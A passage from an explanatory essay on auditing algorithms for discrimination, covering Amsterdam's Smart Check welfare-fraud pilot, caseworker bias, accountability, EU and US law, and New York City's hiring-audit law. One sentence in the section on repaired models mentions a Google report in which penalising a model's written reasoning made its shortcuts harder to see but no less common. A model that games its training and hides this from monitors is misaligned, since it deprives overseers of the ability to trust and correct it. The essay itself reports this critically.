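- **Train on other outcomes** that the firm has recorded, and see whether the gap shrinks.
- **Compare the inputs and past cases** with those that similar firms use and with the full pool of applicants.
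- **Repeat the training.** If an outsider gets much better predictions from the same data, the firm did the job badly, perhaps on purpose.
- **Use invented data.** If Black applicants perform better in the invented data but the resulting screener still prefers white ones, something in the trainer is wrong.
- **Price the alternatives.** American employers can defend a practice that affects groups unequally by showing a business need for it. A model can show how much predicted performance would fall for each reduction in the gap.

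An examiner who repeats a firm's training can miss a biased choice between equally accurate models. The experiments with random seeds and pruning showed that models with the same average accuracy can behave quite differently. A firm could train several and keep the one that suits its prejudices, and an examiner who compared only accuracy would find nothing wrong. The examiner should therefore also retrain the model many times and check whether the gap between groups is unusually large in the firm's version.

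### What examiners may not get

Kleinberg and colleagues' claim depends on new legal duties. Organisations would have to store the training data, record the outcome, inputs and procedure they chose, and let examiners experiment with all of it. Without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) makes a shorter version of the argument with the same condition.

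Some systems, such as those that place online advertisements, retrain so often that their owners may keep no copy of the version that made a particular decision. Storing everything would cost money, but the United States set a precedent after the 2008 financial crisis, when it required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

Secrecy is a harder problem because many public agencies buy their models from companies that want to keep the details of their product private. Rambachan and colleagues use an economic model to show that the right regulation may also depend on how much firms must disclose. If firms have to reveal all their training data and methods, a regulator who cares about equality does best to let them use any input that predicts the outcome. This may not hold if firms can keep their data and methods private.

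Examiners also need to know which group each person belongs to. Organisations often don't record this, sometimes because they believe that not knowing makes them fair. Suppose managers give every saleswoman the lowest possible rating but rate salesmen honestly. A model without sex as an input will treat the ratings as equally informative for everyone, and so underestimate the women. With sex as an input and enough data, it can learn to ignore the women's ratings. The same records would let an examiner discover that the managers had rated women unfairly.

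Organisations can also choose what to show examiners. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk called "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that look best. If a company builds 20 equally accurate versions of a model, and each has an independent 10% chance of looking fair in an audit, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. An examiner should therefore ask how many versions the company tested and choose the test data independently.

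### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, which caseworkers had been doing themselves. An investigator can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. These details come from *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, reprinted by the Pulitzer Center. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

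The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. They trained it to predict whether city staff had judged a case "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the training cases had the label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

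The city then had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse's figures for the first model show how much depended on that decision.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
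| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The table also implies that city staff considered 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others worth investigating. When those rates differ, narrowing the gap between the groups on one measure tends to widen it on another. None of the four measures can show whether the rates differ because the two groups differed or because staff were more suspicious of foreigners, since all but the first are calculated as if the staff's verdicts were correct.

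The city first tested the model in 2022 by running it on recent applications and having experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western one. The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that staff had considered worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and they did the reverse among the remaining cases. This removed most of the gap by nationality, but it increased the gap between full-time parents and other applicants on another measure.

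The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pattern of wrong flags changed again.

| Who or what chose the cases | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in live use | Dutch | Women |

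In live use, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse also reports that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases worth investigating. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but Lighthouse could not fully explain why the bias had reversed.

An account on openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account of the model's performance is better documented because it uses detailed results that the city calculated. The two accounts of bias may be compatible. Suppose that half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women was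 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. The standard error of that difference is about 13, so a gap of 18 could easily be due to chance.

Sources also disagree about how the pilot worked. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city could no longer compare the model's screening with the caseworkers', and so gave up its best test when it mattered most.

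Smart Check's managers wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. A committee of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for an end to the project in March 2022, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

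Stopping the pilot was defensible, because a pilot that can't meet its own conditions should not continue by default. But the public record is still misleading. *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, lists the model as "out of use". Its text, last changed in September 2025, still includes the city's earlier claims that the model judges applications better than staff and treats almost all groups more equally.

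### What the city learned about its caseworkers

To judge the model, Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do. The city found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others, and it then went back to using the caseworkers.

The finding about nationality is weaker than it looks, because a flag counts as wrong only if investigators find nothing. Suppose caseworkers flag 100 Dutch and 100 foreign applicants, and 50 in each group have done nothing wrong. If investigators are stricter with foreigners and find fault with 20 of the innocent ones, the records will show 50 wrong flags for Dutch applicants and 30 for foreigners, which would look like bias against the Dutch.

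The pilot gives the city a reason to check for this. The caseworkers and the reweighted model chose cases differently, yet both made more mistakes about women and Dutch nationals. The cause may be something they shared, such as the investigators' verdicts or the mix of applicants, or it could be a coincidence.

A second team could judge the same files with names and nationalities removed. If it judged foreigners more favourably, the original verdicts were probably biased. The city could also ask the team to read a random sample of files that nobody had flagged, because the city's records contain little information about the irregular applications that caseworkers missed. These checks, like the first test of the model, need not affect anyone's benefits.

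None of this would require a new model. Councillors had been asking about human bias for years. In a 2020 letter, the city government responded to their questions about how the department prevented bias when it handled benefit applications and dealt with complaints of discrimination (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). More recently, the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that the old process had its own biases.

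### Why a repaired model can leave the institution unchanged

Scrapping Smart Check removed one source of bias but left the other in place, and repairing a model can have the same result. The new target for the American health algorithm improved its ranking of patients but did not address why Black patients had received less care. In Rambachan and colleagues' analysis, better data and a better target can remove only the part of a gap that comes from errors in measurement or estimation. A real difference between groups, such as one caused by worse schools, needs a remedy outside the model.

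Repairing a model can also hide the evidence of flaws in its data. Amsterdam's reweighting changed how much each old verdict counted but left the verdicts in the files. Another department could train a new model on those files and reproduce the original problem. Managers who see only the repaired model's even results may conclude that their staff treat everyone equally. This resembles the accident Google reported alongside Gemini 4 Argon, in which a training run penalised a model's written reasoning and shortcuts became harder to see but no less common.

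Sometimes the overseers don't want the institution to change. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that cost may have been the right target for hospitals and insurers that wanted to make money, and the wrong one only for society. Targeting avoidable costs would probably have made them more money. But when a target that is bad for society does benefit the institution using it, showing the institution what the model has learned will change little unless customers, courts or regulators apply pressure.

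### Blaming the model, the data or the nearest person

An organisation that blames "the algorithm" overlooks the people who set the model's target, chose its threshold and deployed it. Connecticut's new law prevents employers from blaming the algorithm as a defence against discrimination claims.

Blaming "the data" is more persuasive because the data often are at fault. But in Amsterdam the data were the verdicts of the city's own staff, and at St George's they were the gradings of the school's own assessors. Other people then decided to use those judgements as a target. It helps to rewrite any sentence about biased data with people as its subject. "The model inherited historical bias" might become "our investigators were stricter with foreigners, and our developers trained a model on their verdicts". The investigation isn't finished until someone can write that second sentence.

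An investigator who looks for the people responsible can also blame the wrong ones. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, operators took much of the blame although they had only limited control over the automation.

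At Smart Check, an enforcement employee was supposed to check every application the model flagged, but had not chosen the target, the training cases or the threshold. A contractor who labels data according to a company's instructions is similarly exposed to blame. The fairest way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have changed the result, and whether they had the information, time and authority to do so. This does not excuse everyone at the bottom of an organisation. The assessors at St George's, for example, made their own judgements, and nobody had told them to mark down foreign names.

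### A review procedure

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for companies to audit their own systems in five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The procedure below combines parts of that framework with lessons from the cases discussed so far, but nobody has tested the combination as a whole.

| Step | What to do | Where it comes from |
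|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the model and data | Save the model, training data, labels, settings, random seeds and threshold before anyone repairs anything | Published: Raji and colleagues collect documents, and Kleinberg and colleagues call for storing the data too |
| 2. Write down the goal | State what the organisation wanted, how the target differs from it and which mistakes matter most | Published: part of scoping, and of research on measurement |
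| 3. Classify the error | Decide whether it is a specification, coverage or model error, or a mixture | Synthesis, though Rambachan and colleagues divide gaps in a similar way |
| 4. Examine the human process | Read the instructions that staff received, have others judge a sample of cases blind, and find out who is missing from the records | Mostly synthesis: Raji and colleagues recommend interviews, mainly with the people who build the system |
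| 5. Name an owner for each repair | Choose a person with the authority to make the change, and set a deadline and a measure of success | Partly published: Raji and colleagues end with a plan for repairs |
| 6. Retest the model and the process | Apply the same test to the model's choices and to people's choices | Published for the model, synthesis for the human process |

Amsterdam's experience shows why the first step matters. When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse, it could not recreate the original split of cases into training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain.

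Privacy law prevented the city from giving Lighthouse individual records, so Lighthouse designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. This was slow, and Lighthouse had to trust the city's figures, but the arrangement gave outsiders far more information than they usually get, and other public bodies could copy it.

The organisation should write down the goal before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, if it has a table like Amsterdam's, it can pick whichever measure makes its model look fair. People affected by the model can help at this stage. For example, Amsterdam's committee of benefit recipients persuaded the city to drop age as an input, although the city rejected its main advice.

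Repairs tend not to happen unless someone is responsible for them. Utrecht, another Dutch city, had a policy for responsible algorithms but did not apply its guidelines consistently, according to a December 2025 audit summarised in Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025). The audit also found that mostly nobody followed up or monitored the risks. The person responsible for a repair should also control the cause of the problem. If recruiters mark women down, the head of recruitment can change how they work, while a data scientist can change only how the model treats their decisions.

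For the last step, an organisation needs a test that works equally well on people and programs. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose risk-adjusted regression, which looks for disparities, intended or not, between people with the same estimated risk or qualifications. It avoids adjusting for factors unrelated to the decision's purpose. If an employer requires staff to be tall for no good reason, comparing men and women of the same height will show no gap, even though the rule excludes far more women.

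Independent examples of such work are still scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that researchers have published comparatively few evaluations of the systems that public bodies use. It audits a public employment agency's system using five years of real decisions, and covers the whole recruitment process because a model's effect depends on what people do before and after it produces a score.

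### Liability and the law in late 2026

An organisation that discovers discrimination in its own practices may have to pay damages. In the United States, a practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody meant it to (*disparate impact*). An internal study that measures such an effect could help a plaintiff prove it, so lawyers may advise a company not to commission one.

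In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to move away from the doctrine wherever the law allows. Workers can still sue their employers, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. States can also act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did when it settled with Earnest three months after the order. American companies therefore face less pressure from federal agencies to look for bias, but what they find can still be used against them in court.

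The European Union's AI Act takes a more direct approach, requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act allows them to process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions, which partly solves the problem of missing group data.

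These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a developer might satisfy the rule by reweighting its data, as Amsterdam did, without asking why its staff had produced skewed verdicts.

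### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, so there is some evidence on whether such a requirement works. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. For each racial group and sex, the audit reports the rate at which candidates advance, divided by the rate for the most successful group. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not specify what employers must do about a bad result.

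In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit.

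Employers have a financial incentive not to publish bad audit results. *Null Compliance* calculates that the maximum fine is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. No federal rule protects an employer from being sued over what its published audit shows. An employer may therefore decide not to run an audit, or to run one and keep it private if the results are bad.

This makes the published results hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits. They cite an earlier count in which 96% of the published ratios were above 0.8, but they also show that many tools could fall below 0.8 once applicants of unknown race or sex are included. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. If it also rejected 20 applicants who did not state their sex, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67, if they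 were all women, to 0.96, if they were all men.

The required statistics can also miss how employers use a tool. If the tool gives scores, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is one-ninth of a man's.

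Even an accurate ratio doesn't show what caused a gap. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's training data. The audits therefore can't establish whether a model learned from biased recruiters, had too little data or was badly designed.

Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. The city's oversight of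 its own software has a similar weakness. A later state audit criticised it for relying on departments to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to stop using automated tools, even without enforcement. Whether applicants benefited is unknown, because employers who go back to human screeners don't have to publish anything about those screeners' bias.

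A better law would let regulators decide which tools it covers, require a public archive of all audits, and let auditors examine the training data and the target. It could also offer some protection from liability to organisations that find a problem and promptly fix it in both the model and the human process. That protection would need to depend on retesting by outsiders, or companies could use a quick audit to avoid liability.
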